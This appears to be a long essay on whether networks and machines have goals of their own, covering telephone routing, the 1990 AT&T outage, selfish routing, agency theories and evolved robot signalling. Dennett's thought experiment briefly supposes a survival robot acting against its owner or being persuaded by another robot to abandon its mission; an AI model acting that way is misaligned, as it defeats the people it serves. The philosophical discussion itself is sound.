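A detour uses two circuits where a direct call uses one. If three cities have ten circuits between each pair, the network can carry 30 direct calls but only 15 detours. A detour can also push other calls off their direct links, so that they need detours too. If each detour causes more than one further detour on average, the number of detours grows, much as a disturbance does in Turing's atomic pile. A busy network can then end up carrying far fewer calls than it has room for.

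Engineers prevent this with trunk reservation. When a link is nearly full, the network refuses to send detoured calls over it and keeps the last few circuits for direct calls. According to Gibbens and Turner, reserving space for half a dozen calls may be enough on a link that can carry several hundred. The network then rejects some calls it could have carried, but carries more calls overall.

To decide how many circuits to reserve, Gibbens and colleagues suggest minimising the rate of lost revenue. On a single link, this is:

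λ₁*B*₁ + *c*λ₂*B*₂

Here, λ₁ and λ₂ are the amounts of direct and detour traffic, and *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the shares of each that the link blocks. A direct call has a value of 1 and a detour has a value of *c*, which the researchers set at ½ for a two-link detour.

Suppose the 10-circuit link from the earlier example gets 4 erlangs of detour traffic on top of its 8 erlangs of direct traffic. The direct calls have a total value of 8 and the detours 2, so the link could lose up to 10.

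| Circuits reserved | Direct calls refused | Detours refused | Value lost, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.2% | 30.2% | 3.02 |
| 1 | 22.4% | 50.4% | 2.80 |
| 2 | 17.9% | 65.6% | 2.75 |
| 3 | 15.3% | 77.4% | 2.77 |

The best policy is to reserve two circuits. But if someone valued a detour as much as a direct call and set *c* at 1, the best policy would be to reserve none, even with the same circuits and callers. Nobody could work out the right value of *c* by examining the link, because it depends on what the company wants from the link.

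Ingham and Elvidge studied reservation that gave incoming calls priority over outgoing ones on the links between the top tier and the exchanges below it. They found that it could improve performance in abnormal conditions and did no harm under normal load. In the London model, though, reservation made the network's overall performance slightly worse while improving service for the smaller streams of traffic. Again, people have to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

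### A network that learns from delays

Dynamic Alternative Routing stores one detour per destination. Boyan and Littman (1994), in *Packet Routing in Dynamically Changing Networks*, introduced Q-routing, in which a network learns much more. Q-routing handles packets of data, which wait in a queue when a link is busy, whereas a telephone call is refused. Every node keeps a table of estimated delivery times to each destination through each neighbour, and sends each packet to the neighbour with the lowest estimate for its destination.

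The neighbour immediately sends back its own best estimate of the time remaining, and the node corrects its table:

change in estimate = η × (*q* + *s* + *t* − old estimate)

In this formula, *q* is the time the packet spent in the node's queue, *s* is the time it took to reach the neighbour, and *t* is the neighbour's estimate for the rest of the trip. The learning rate, η, was usually 0.5. Suppose a node has an estimate of 20 for one neighbour. A packet waits for 3 units of time and takes 1 to cross the link, and the neighbour returns an estimate of 12. The total is 16, so the node moves its estimate halfway towards 16, to 18. If a delay had instead raised the estimate above the one for another neighbour, the node would have sent its next packet for the same destination to that other neighbour.

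Boyan and Littman tested Q-routing in simulation, mainly on an irregular grid of 36 nodes, against a router that always used the path with the fewest links. In light traffic, the two performed about equally well once Q-routing had learned the layout. In heavy traffic, the shortest-path router sent too many packets through two nodes in the middle, and the queues grew out of control. Q-routing learned to send some traffic on a longer route across the top of the grid, and it handled a higher load before becoming congested. When the researchers disconnected links during a run, Q-routing quickly found other routes.

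It was slower to adapt when traffic became lighter again, and it never fully returned to the shortest paths. A node only updates its estimate for the neighbour it is using, so if its estimate for a better route is too high, it may never correct it. Boyan and Littman tried to fix this by having nodes collect estimates from all their neighbours before each decision. That worked well in light traffic, but in heavy traffic the network kept switching back and forth between two bottlenecks, and delays were longer than with the basic method.

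The researchers acknowledged that their simulations were "not fully realistic" as models of telecommunications networks. Andrag later found Q-routing a viable alternative to other adaptive methods (*Reinforcement learning for routing in communication networks*, 2003).

Q-routing discovers routes that nobody programmed into it, so it is harder to say that its engineers made its choices for it. The engineers still chose what it learns from. It learns which routes are fast, but it cannot learn whether fast delivery is worth having. Whether any kind of learning could make a goal the system's own is a further question.

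### Reversing the objective

One way to see whose goal a network serves is to reverse its objective, which changes the mathematics very little. *Programming and Control Problems Arising from Optimal Routing in Telephone Networks* (1966), a Bell Labs paper, treats optimal routing as choosing routes to "achieve extrema", which can be minima or maxima, of some measure of performance, such as the probability that a call gets blocked.

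An engineer could make more calls fail in Dynamic Alternative Routing just by swapping what the exchange does after a success and after a failure. The exchange would then draw a new detour whenever a call got through and keep the old one whenever a call failed. With the two detours from before, it would stay with the better one for only 1.1 calls on average and with the worse one for 2. About 36 per cent of the calls that needed a detour would fail, instead of 17 per cent. The engineer could also make the exchange lose nearly all calls by having it refuse a call whenever it found a free circuit.

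If the engineer replaced "lowest estimate" with "highest estimate" in Q-routing, the nodes would learn to send packets by the slowest routes they could find. Because a packet can go round in circles, there is no limit to how slow a route can be, and the estimates could keep rising as long as the network ran. The network would still have the same number of nodes and connections and learn in the same way.

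As with the animats, the structure doesn't favour success over failure. The preference for carrying calls comes from the engineers and their employer. British Telecom owned the patent on Dynamic Alternative Routing, titled *Routing of Network Traffic*, and earned money when calls got through. Callers benefited too, but they had no say in the value of *c*.

One objection to this test is that a goal can be a system's own even if someone outside can reverse it. A surgeon who knew enough about brains might be able to reverse a cat's appetite so that it avoided food, but we wouldn't conclude that its original hunger belonged to someone else.

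Who suffers from the reversal seems more important. The altered cat would starve, while the altered network would remain undamaged and powered on, turning away calls until customers complained. The callers and the company would be worse off, but it is hard to see how the network would be, unless someone decided to scrap it.

### The AT&T failure of January 1990

On Monday 15 January 1990, AT&T's long-distance network in the United States began rejecting about half of its calls. The trouble spread from one switching centre to another and lasted nine hours. The cause was an error in a program, not a reversal of the network's objective, although the failure looked a little like the events in Arthur C. Clarke's story.

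AT&T published a technical account, which Kemp (1990) reposted online as *AT&T Crash Statement*. At about 2:30 in the afternoon, a switch in New York had a minor hardware problem and stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds while it recovered. This was routine. It signalled the switches connected to it not to send it calls, and they recorded it as out of service. Once it recovered, it started sending calls again, and the other switches began to update their records.

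If two calls from New York reached a switch within a hundredth of a second of each other during the update, the error caused damage to some of the switch's data. The processor that handled the messages shut down to restart itself, and a duplicate took over. But another closely spaced pair of calls could shut down the duplicate too, which cut the switch off from the network that carried the messages. Burke (1995) explains in *All Circuits are Busy Now* that when a switch recovered, it sent out the calls that had built up, and these arrived close together at other switches and shut them down in turn. He traces the error to a single misplaced instruction.

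All 114 of AT&T's switches had the same error because the company had installed the new software on all of them in mid-December. The error was in a backup feature meant to make the network more reliable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Reaches Out to Public and Apologizes for Breakdown* (1990). After the usual remedies failed, engineers stabilised the network by suspending message traffic on the backup links, which reduced the number of messages reaching the affected processors. They cleared the last link at 11:30 p.m.

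The number of lost calls is less certain than the cause. AT&T said that callers dialled 148 million calls on its network that day and that it completed about 83 million (Sims, 1990, *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*), which leaves 65 million. Burke gives "over 50 million", and *Crashing the System*, HackerNoon's extract from Bruce Sterling's book on computer hacking, gives about 70 million. AT&T's own figures seem the best guide, but they measure calls rather than people. The company normally carried about 80 million calls a day, and this was a quiet public holiday, so many of the 148 million were probably repeat attempts by the same people.

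The network did not have the goal of staying broken, even by the loose standard that gives a thermostat a goal. A thermostat turns on the heat when an open window cools the room, but the switches did nothing to bring the failures back once the engineers had stopped them by reducing the flow of messages. The failures had continued through several earlier repair attempts because those attempts left the cause in place.

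AT&T reproduced the fault in its laboratory and corrected it. The company at first could not completely rule out sabotage, but a later review by BTW Media found no source that proved an attack. The failure needed only dense connections, the same faulty program at every switch, and a steady supply of calls to spread.

This was an extreme case of a common pattern. GAO's *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), a survey for the US Congress, counted 1,006 sizeable telephone failures in 1990 and 1991. Software caused 198 of them, fewer than hardware did, but the software failures affected an average of about 187,000 customers each, compared with about 29,000 for hardware. One software failure in 1990, which may well have been AT&T's, affected 21.7 million customers. Without it, the software average would still be about 78,000.

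AT&T itself, not a switch, made at least one selfish choice that afternoon. Callers could have reached its competitors by dialling an access code, but according to Sims, AT&T's operators at first refused to tell them so, even when asked. This protected the company's business at its customers' expense. AT&T's chairman later admitted that the refusal had made the problem worse, and the company eventually told operators to give the codes to residential customers who requested them.

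### Selfish routing

Users can still choose selfishly in a network that lets them pick their own routes. Computer scientists call this selfish routing, and the standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who discussed a choice between two roads in 1920.

Suppose 1,000 drivers travel from one town to another every morning. The long road always takes an hour. The short road takes an hour if all of them use it, half an hour if half of them do, and so on in proportion. Each driver wants to arrive as soon as possible. The short road is never slower than the long one, and it is faster if even one driver stays off it, so they all take it and spend an hour on the road.

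They could do better. If a share *x* of the drivers takes the short road, the average journey in hours is:

(1 − *x*) × 1 + *x* × *x* = 1 − *x* + *x*²

The average journey time is lowest when *x* is ½. Half of the drivers then take an hour and the other half take 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes. When drivers follow their own interests, the average is 60 minutes, which is 4/3 as long as it needs to be.

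The better arrangement doesn't last if drivers can choose their own road. Suppose 600 of them are on the short road, which then takes 36 minutes. A driver who leaves the long road to join them saves about 24 minutes, but she adds 3.6 seconds to each of the other 600 journeys, a total of 36 minutes. Her choice is selfish in the sense that she gains less than the others lose, even if she wishes them no harm.

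If a traffic controller assigned the drivers to roads and cared only about the average, the same two roads would give an average journey of 45 minutes. The only difference is that the controller has one standard of success, while the drivers had 1,000 separate ones. The roads are as simple as a network can be, so the selfishness can't have come from their complexity. Making the network more complicated wouldn't necessarily make the result worse. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that if delays increase in a straight line with traffic, selfish routing can never make the average delay more than 4/3 of the best possible, however many roads there are.

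Telephone engineers face a similar conflict. Gibbens and colleagues introduce trunk reservation with the remark that "individual and social optima rarely coincide". A detour helps the person whose call gets through, but it takes two circuits that other callers may need. *Fixed point models of loss networks* uses the term "implied cost" for what the network loses by carrying a call, which is similar to the 36 minutes that the other drivers lose. Callers have separate interests, as the drivers do, but they don't choose the routes, so the company can program the exchanges to take everyone's calls into account.

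The two cases can be hard to tell apart from the traffic alone. In a network like Pigou's, Q-routing would probably crowd the short route too, because each node picks the fastest route for the packet it is handling and ignores the delay this causes other packets. The nodes might look as selfish as the drivers, even though a node gains nothing from sending a packet by the faster route, whereas a driver who takes the short road gets to work earlier.

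## What makes a goal a system's own

The commuter's goal of a fast journey seems to be her own in a way that the Q-routing node's does not. Writers on agency have used three main tests to tell such goals apart.

A goal fails the origin test if a designer, owner or user supplied it. It passes the stake test if the system itself is better or worse off depending on whether it achieves the goal. It passes the revision test if the system can regulate the goal, for example by changing it or giving it up.

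These tests often disagree. A sheepdog's urge to gather sheep came from breeders and a trainer, so it fails the origin test. Yet a sheepdog shut in a flat for a month seems worse off, whatever happens to the sheep. A heating controller can revise a goal by learning when a family is out and lowering its target temperature for those hours, but neither temperature is better or worse for the controller.

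Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, distinguish three senses of autonomy that partly match these tests. Self-regulation is a system's ability to keep going by itself. Authenticity means that an individual's actions depend on its experience and learning rather than on outside manipulation. Self-governance means following rules of one's own making, which they think requires some form of consciousness. They base their model of agency on authenticity because it requires neither life nor consciousness. By their standard, a single-celled organism regulates itself but isn't authentic, since its reaction to light depends on what kind of organism it is, not its individual history. So whether agency begins with bacteria or much later depends on the test.

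The revision test is incomplete because a system needs some standard for judging whether a new goal is better than the old one. A woman may give up smoking because she wants to see her grandchildren grow up, but she can't keep justifying each want by another forever, and eventually she reaches one that she simply has. Hall's machines were stuck with their utility functions for the same reason.

Gomila and Müller (2012), in *Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems*, define a cognitive system as one that learns from experience and uses its knowledge flexibly to achieve its own goals. They don't require it to be alive, because that would rule out artificial cognition from the start. But they list how an artificial system could have its own goals as a question on which the field still needs to advance. People who start with organisms give the most detailed answer, which relies mainly on the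 stake test.

### Jonas on metabolism

A living cell, unlike a brick, lasts only because it keeps taking in food, breaking it down, and using the energy and materials to replace parts that wear out. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in the 1960s that this gives an organism a goal that no brick has. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) quotes him as writing of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal."

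Jonas also thought that organisms and artefacts have different kinds of identity. If a shipyard replaces every plank of a ship over thirty years, the ship remains the same ship because its owners and the port authorities keep treating it as the same ship. A cell also replaces its materials, but it stays a single thing whether or not anyone is watching. Jonas described this kind of identity as "owned by, not loaned to its subject". Barandiaran and colleagues add that some things must have this kind of identity. If every individual needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, each observer would need another observer, without end.

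The need to keep working is a burden, but Jonas thought it also brought a kind of freedom. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, uses Jonas's names for both. A cell's "thermodynamic predicament" is that it must constantly spend energy or fall apart. Its "needful freedom" is the degree of self-determination it has in meeting that need.

The fact that a process stops unless it does certain things isn't enough, though, to show that it has the goal of continuing. A candle flame is also precarious, but nobody thinks it is trying to stay alight.

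### Autopoiesis

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave a more exact account of what a cell does and a flame doesn't. They used the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for "self-making", for the way a system continually makes its own parts. Jaeger describes how this works in a free-living cell:

1. The cell's metabolism makes proteins, fats and the building blocks of DNA.
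2. The proteins fold into working shapes and the fats assemble into membranes, which requires the right chemical conditions inside the cell.
3. The membranes, with the proteins embedded in them, maintain those conditions by controlling what enters and leaves.
4. Some of the folded proteins are the enzymes that run the metabolism, so the process can continue.

If any of these stages stopped, the others would soon stop too. Every structure that channels the cell's chemistry depends on other structures in the cell and helps to produce others. By contrast, a flame doesn't make the wick or the column of wax that give it its shape, and it doesn't replace the wick when the wick runs out. A telephone exchange doesn't make its own relays either.

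### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues developed these ideas into a definition of agency. They objected that earlier definitions relied on words such as "action" and "goal", which are as hard to explain as agency itself. They proposed that a system is an agent only if it meets three conditions.

To meet the condition of individuality, a system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A gas in a bottle fails this condition because the bottle holds the gas together. A desk, a lamp and a computer also fail it, since they make up a "workplace" only because we find it convenient to group them.

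Asymmetry means that the system starts and modulates its exchanges with the environment, rather than just undergoing them. This was the hardest condition to define. Barandiaran and colleagues considered defining the agent as whatever supplies the energy for an action, but the wind supplies most of the energy when a bird glides. They also considered measuring whether the system or the environment has more statistical influence on the other. That fails to separate a woman who dives off a cliff from one who falls, because gravity dominates both descents and they differ physically for only a split second.

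Their solution was to look for a change in the terms of the exchange:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), during some period *T*

*S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of its environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two lines are symmetrical because the system and the environment each change in response to both states. In the third line, the system changes *p*, which is some part of *Q*. Before she jumps, the diver is interacting with solid ground. With a few muscle movements, she replaces those conditions with free fall, and gravity can then pull her down. The woman who slips does not change the conditions herself.

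Normativity requires that the system regulate the exchange by a standard of its own, which it can fail to meet. A planet doesn't qualify, because it can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they follow no such standard, so they aren't actions. An exchange can also meet a system's own standard without being that system's action. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets the kitten's needs, but the cat is the one acting.

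Barandiaran and colleagues then describe an organisation that would meet all three conditions. It is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and makes at least one other possible, so any of them would tend to run down if separated from the rest. The network also adjusts its interactions with the environment in ways that help keep some of its processes going.

Their clearest example is a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient. It has no sense of its position in space. When the sugar level around it rises or falls as it swims, it changes how often its flagella, the whip-like threads that propel it, reverse direction. On average, this takes it towards more sugar. The table below gives their assessment of the bacterium and applies the same conditions to two machines.

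| System | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient | Yes. It makes and maintains its own parts, including its membrane. | Yes. It powers its swimming and adjusts its direction. | Yes. The sugar feeds the processes that keep it in existence. | Yes |
| Thermostat | No. A factory made it, and it can't repair itself. | Partly. It switches the heating on and off, which changes how the room warms. | No. The householder chooses 20 degrees, and a cold room does the thermostat no harm. | No |
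| Telephone network | No. Engineers decide what belongs to it, and technicians replace its parts. | Partly. Callers start the calls, but the network selects paths and refuses some calls. | No. The company decides how many lost calls are acceptable. | No |

The "partly" entries are open to argument. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides whether to treat something as a changed condition or as an ordinary change of state. An engineer could describe a closing relay either way. But the machines fail the other two conditions however we settle this. By Barandiaran and colleagues' account, a system that only optimises a function fixed from outside is not a model of agency, so the account excludes Q-routing and the animats too.

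The result for the telephone network may change if we include the company that runs it. A telephone company earns money when calls get through, and pays technicians to repair the exchanges so that calls keep getting through. Each process supports another, and the company may go bankrupt if they fail. Barandiaran and colleagues allow the processes in a network to be social habits as well as chemical reactions. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that their conditions don't mention being alive, and argues that this kind of approach can show that some systems with human members are autonomous agents. AT&T's refusal to give out its competitors' access codes could then count as a selfish choice by an agent. But AT&T contained thousands of people who already had goals, so even if it was an agent, that gives us no reason to expect the equipment alone to be one.

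The stake test also matters to moral status, meaning whether we should take a thing into account for its own sake. On many views, we can wrong a being only if it has interests, and it has interests only if things can go well or badly for it. Someone who smashes a thermostat may wrong its owner, but not the thermostat. But passing the test may not be enough for moral status. Sugar is good for a bacterium in that it keeps it alive, yet hardly anyone thinks we wrong bacteria by washing our hands. Many philosophers think that interests also require feeling.

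### Agency before intelligence

In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) defines agency as the capacity to make independent, self-interested decisions. He thinks it comes from the need to capture energy and maintain oneself, and argues that evolution produced it in bacteria, slime moulds and insects long before it produced high intelligence. A bacterium takes in energy and acts on its surroundings, whereas a virus outside a cell is inert.

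His examples show how much an organism can do without abstract thought. Bees can solve counting tasks without a concept of number because they fly past the objects in a pattern that simplifies what they see. A slime mould has tackled a difficult mathematical problem by changing shape in response to light.

This is a good argument against the view that only highly intelligent systems have agency, but it doesn't show that agency is simple. The bacterium *E. coli* has more than 4,000 genes, and its chemistry is far more intricate than a thermostat's wiring, so agency may still require some minimum of complexity.

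Hossaini also suggests looking for agency on the Internet by auditing the energy use of digital systems for unexplained patterns, which he compares to the search for radio signals from aliens. This audit would be a better test than Koch's count of transistors, because it tests for something that captures energy to maintain itself. But most unexplained power use would probably have a more ordinary cause, such as secret cryptocurrency mining.

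### Jaeger's case against algorithms

Jaeger uses the organism-based account to argue that no algorithm is an agent. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A true agent can set its own goals.
2. Organisms can do this because they make themselves. Their primary goal is to go on existing, and nobody assigned it to them.
3. An algorithm doesn't make itself. People supply its instructions, its data, the function it optimises and the computer it runs on, so its goals come from outside.
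4. A computer keeps software separate from hardware. In a cell, by contrast, the genes help to make the enzymes that read them. An algorithm can't make its own hardware, so putting it in a robot doesn't turn it into an agent.
5. An algorithm exists in a "small world", where every problem is well defined. An organism lives in a "large world" of scarce and ambiguous information, and has to work out what is relevant to its survival. Nothing is relevant to an algorithm, because it needs nothing.
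6. Adding more parameters, layers or data changes none of this, so algorithms won't become agents by growing.

The last step supports the first claim of the telephone network argument. Jaeger writes that agency depends on organisation and is "not a matter of size or scale". He distinguishes two kinds of complexity that are easy to confuse. A process has computational complexity if nobody can predict its result without working through the steps. A system has organisational complexity if its parts produce and constrain one another, as a cell's do. Turing's number program for the Manchester computer was hard to predict, but it had no part in producing the machine that ran it. Jaeger therefore has a better reason than Wyard had to deny that unpredictability amounts to agency.

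His other premises are less secure. The premise about outside goals relies on the origin test, which would also imply that the sheepdog's urge to herd is not its own. The separation of software from hardware makes a practical difference, because someone can store a program, delete it and load it again without affecting how it works. But laboratories also freeze bacteria for years and revive them, and we don't conclude that the bacteria never had goals.

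Jaeger's premise about small worlds could mean two things. If he means that algorithms can't deal with vague and ambiguous problems, the premise is much less plausible now that language models routinely handle vague requests. If he means that no solution matters to the algorithm, he may well be right, but then the premise adds little to the one about organisms making themselves. His argument depends almost entirely on whether only a self-making system can have goals of its own.

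Jaeger leaves some room for artificial agents. He accepts that a computer can simulate a self-producing system, though he thinks the simulation would be incomplete. He also predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory.

### Is self-maintenance enough?

For López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, even a system that makes and maintains itself may fall short of agency. They separate four properties that other writers often run together:

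- Autonomy: the system regenerates the structures that hold it together, while taking in matter and energy from outside.
- Goal-directedness: its activity favours the conditions in which it can keep going.
- Agency: it adjusts its dealings with the environment in the light of possible futures, using an organisation that it maintains itself.
- Open-endedness: it can rebuild the range of things that it senses, does and aims at.

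Suppose one cell repairs its membrane after a poison has damaged it, while another swims away as soon as the poison's concentration begins to rise. Both maintain themselves, but only the second acts before it is damaged. López-Díaz and Gershenson call this anticipation, and they don't think it requires a separate mechanism for making predictions. A cell's parts act, decay and need replacing at different rates, so what the cell does now affects whether it can continue later.

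They criticise accounts that equate agency with stable, self-correcting behaviour, because a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat can all behave somewhat like this. They cite Barandiaran and colleagues as holding such an account, which seems a little unfair, since a thermostat fails two of the three conditions in *Defining Agency*. But they are right that repairing damage and avoiding it are different abilities.

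Anticipation without self-maintenance isn't enough either. With trunk reservation, the telephone network adjusts its present behaviour to calls that haven't arrived yet. Engineers built in that foresight, and the network does nothing to maintain it. López-Díaz and Gershenson likewise note that a thermostat's function comes from its user or designer. Their criteria are still a theoretical proposal, and they call the measurable signs they suggest for each property provisional.

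### Dennett's survival machine

Tracing a machine's goals to its makers doesn't settle whether those goals are its own, because our goals also came from somewhere. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) used two machines to examine where ours came from.

The coin tester in an American soft-drink machine goes into a particular state when someone inserts a quarter. If the owner moves the machine to Panama, a quarter-balboa will put it into the same state, because for years the two coins had the same size, weight and metal. Accepting the Panamanian coin was a mistake in the United States, but it is the machine's purpose in Panama, where accepting an American quarter is the mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so the standard of success must depend on the people who use it.

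The other machine is a robot. Dennett imagines a man who wants to see the 25th century and arranges to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. A fixed shelter couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway through it, so he builds a giant robot to carry the capsule. The robot has to find energy and avoid danger for more than 400 years, with nobody awake to guide it. Other sleepers may have built robots too, and his may have to compete with them for fuel and water or form alliances with them.

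No designer could plan all this in advance. The robot would have to set its own subsidiary goals, some of which might take a century to achieve. It might also act against its owner's interests. Another robot could even persuade it to abandon its mission and sacrifice itself for something else.

Many philosophers would say that the robot has only borrowed goals, because it exists solely to protect the sleeper. Dennett answers that if the robot's goals are borrowed because of why it came to exist, ours are too. Richard Dawkins calls us "survival machines" for our genes, because natural selection designed our bodies to preserve them. We can still ignore that purpose, as people do when they use contraception. Dennett's essay is mainly about whether thoughts have meaning in their own right, but the argument applies equally well to goals.

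Many philosophers weren't persuaded. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) wrote that he had been dumbfounded by how willing they were to dismiss the idea as too radical, since he regarded the biology behind it as uncontroversial. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a compromise in which the robot couldn't have meanings of its own on the day it was finished, but could acquire them by learning during its years of service. His proposal resembles van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's idea of authenticity. Jerry Fodor objected that no clear point marks the end of training, so any line between learning a meaning and having one would be arbitrary.

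### How organism theorists can reply

Organism theorists can point out two differences between genes and the sleeper. The sleeper gave the robot its purpose deliberately, whereas genes have no intentions and, as Dennett acknowledges, no one planned us. Genes are also parts of the organism, and, as Jaeger stresses, a gene has an effect only inside a cell that makes the machinery to read it. The sleeper is a passenger, and the robot could put him down without damaging itself.

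Suppose the capsule's cooling breaks down in 2150 and the sleeper dies. The robot has failed completely by its builder's standard, but its motors and batteries still work perfectly. A cat that keeps failing to find food, by contrast, soon dies. Because the robot survives its failure, protecting the sleeper is not its own goal by the stake test.

The robot's search for energy is harder to dismiss. The robot is precarious because it will stop unless it keeps finding fuel. Over four centuries it would probably need to replace nearly all its parts, and if it made those parts itself, it would come close to meeting all three conditions for agency. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, so they would have little reason to exclude the robot. López-Díaz and Gershenson also allow that a synthetic, nonliving system could be an agent. Jaeger would presumably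 still object if an ordinary computer program controlled the robot.

Dennett's robot example seriously weakens the origin test. If a goal is our own only when nothing outside us gave it to us, nobody has goals of their own. The example doesn't refute the stake test, but a machine that had to rebuild itself might pass that test.

### People who die for a cause

The stake test faces a counterexample if "going well" just means staying in existence. A woman might go on hunger strike to win the vote for women, and die. Her goal would be as clearly her own as any goal could be, and she would have put it ahead of satisfying her hunger, which is the kind of goal Jonas thought basic to life.

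In a footnote on such cases, Jaeger says that most organisms that sacrifice themselves do so for offspring, relatives or others of their kind, as evolutionary theory would predict. He treats human suicide as an exception, and observes that overcoming the instinct to survive takes considerable effort. But the hunger striker may have no children, and may be dying for strangers. Even if evolution explains why people are capable of this, it doesn't follow that she is secretly trying to preserve her genes. The effort she needs to overcome the instinct is a sign of how much the other goal matters to her.

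Barandiaran and colleagues have a better answer, because they don't limit an agent's standards to biological survival. Habits, a coherent way of behaving and a social identity can also maintain themselves, and a person can adopt a standard from her society and make it her own. The hunger striker might feel that eating would keep her body alive but end her identity as a campaigner.

This better explains why she refuses food than how her death could be a success. Her death also ends her habits and her life as a campaigner. The movement may continue, but if that is what counts, the goal seems to belong to the movement, which is odd for such a personal decision.

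A simpler view would be that precariousness may explain how things first come to matter to a creature, without limiting what can matter to it later. A baby can't survive without the people who feed her. Thirty years later, she may care about them for their own sake and risk her life for them.

The hunger striker also shows a weakness in the argument that the telephone network isn't an agent because it can't choose selfishly. She gives up her life for others, so her choice isn't selfish, but she is certainly an agent. A better reason to deny that the network is an agent is that nothing it does matters to it.

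## How competition for survival produces selfish choice

Selfish behaviour can spread through a population whose members don't want anything. This takes only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin stated in 1970 and put more abstractly in 1985. *The Selfish Machine* uses them to compare living things with AI systems:

1. Variation: the members of the population differ from one another.
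2. Differing success: some variants leave more descendants than others.
3. Inheritance: descendants tend to resemble their parents.

The conditions don't require genes, brains or even life, and a chain letter meets them. People copy it, sometimes with changes, and a version that threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain may get more copies than a polite one. The letter then spreads to its readers' detriment, although it has no interest in being copied.

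A telephone network doesn't meet the conditions, even when it seems to be selecting detours. Under Dynamic Alternative Routing, a successful detour never produces slightly altered copies of itself, because the exchange only draws detours from a fixed list.

### A hoarder at 1 per cent

Suppose that 99 per cent of the birds on an island call out when they find food, and others come and share it. The remaining 1 per cent stay silent and eat. These hoarders leave 5 per cent more offspring than the sharers on average, and young birds behave as their parents did. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives the standard formula for how selection changes a variant's share of the population in one generation:

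new share = old share × variant's fitness ÷ average fitness

Fitness here means the rate of reproduction. If hoarders make up 1 per cent of the birds and have a fitness of 1.05, while sharers have a fitness of 1, the average fitness is 1.0005. The hoarders' share then rises to 1.0495 per cent, an increase too small for anyone watching the birds to notice.

The ratio of hoarders to sharers starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 5% each generation. To reach 99 to 1, it has to grow by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801, which takes 189 generations.

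| Generation | Hoarders |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 150 | 94% |
| 189 | 99% |

This can happen without any bird intending it or the population benefiting. If silence makes food harder to find, the population may shrink while the hoarders take it over, because only their success relative to the sharers matters. The calculation assumes that the 5 per cent advantage stays the same, but in practice it might shrink as fewer birds call out.

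Now suppose a breeder removes a tenth of the hoarders in each generation before they reproduce. The ratio of hoarders to sharers then changes by a factor of 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 per generation, so the hoarders' share halves about every 12 generations. After 50 generations, only about 6 birds in 10,000 are hoarders. They still get more food than the sharers, but food no longer determines which birds reproduce. If the breeder removed fewer than about 1 hoarder in 21, the hoarders would still spread, but more slowly.

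### Robots that hide their food

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) created a similar situation with simulated robots. Ten robots at a time searched an arena three metres square, which contained a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range, from the colour of the paper underneath. It gained a point for every twentieth of a second at the food and lost one for every twentieth at the poison. Each robot could also give off blue light, which the others could see, without losing points. A blue light beside the food would help others find it, but only eight robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away.

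Each robot's controller had ten inputs and three outputs, and its genes set the strengths of the 30 connections between them. The strengths started at random, so the first robots couldn't steer towards a light. Each generation had 100 colonies of ten robots. The researchers selected a fifth of the 1,000 robots as parents, recombined and mutated their genes, and repeated this for 500 generations.

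The researchers compared four versions of this process, with 20 separate runs of each. The robots in a colony were either genetically identical or unrelated, and the parents were either the 200 robots with the best individual scores or all the robots from the 20 best colonies. In control runs, they disabled the blue lights.

| Robots in a colony | What competed | Signals that evolved | Foraging compared with no lights |
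|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Colonies | Near the food in 12 runs, near the poison in 8 | Better |
| Identical | Individual robots | Near the food or near the poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Colonies | Near the food or near the poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Individual robots | Far from the food | Worse |

When identical robots competed as colonies, in some runs they lit up at the food and approached blue light. In the other runs they lit up at the poison, and in nearly all of those runs they avoided blue light. Signalling at the food worked better, with an average score of about 260 compared with 197 for signalling at the poison.

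Identical robots also evolved useful signals when they competed individually. A robot that led its clones to the food was helping copies of its own genes, as a honeybee does when she dies defending her colony. But under individual competition, robots that had evolved to warn of poison did so only 18 per cent of the time when they detected it, compared with 82 per cent when whole colonies competed.

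Unrelated robots that competed individually would have been better off without lights. In all 20 runs they tended to light up when they were far from the food, and in 17 runs the other robots were still attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the robots flashed at random at first, and because they gathered at the food, there was more blue light there. Following blue light therefore helped robots find food. Once they followed it, a robot that lit up elsewhere could draw its competitors away.

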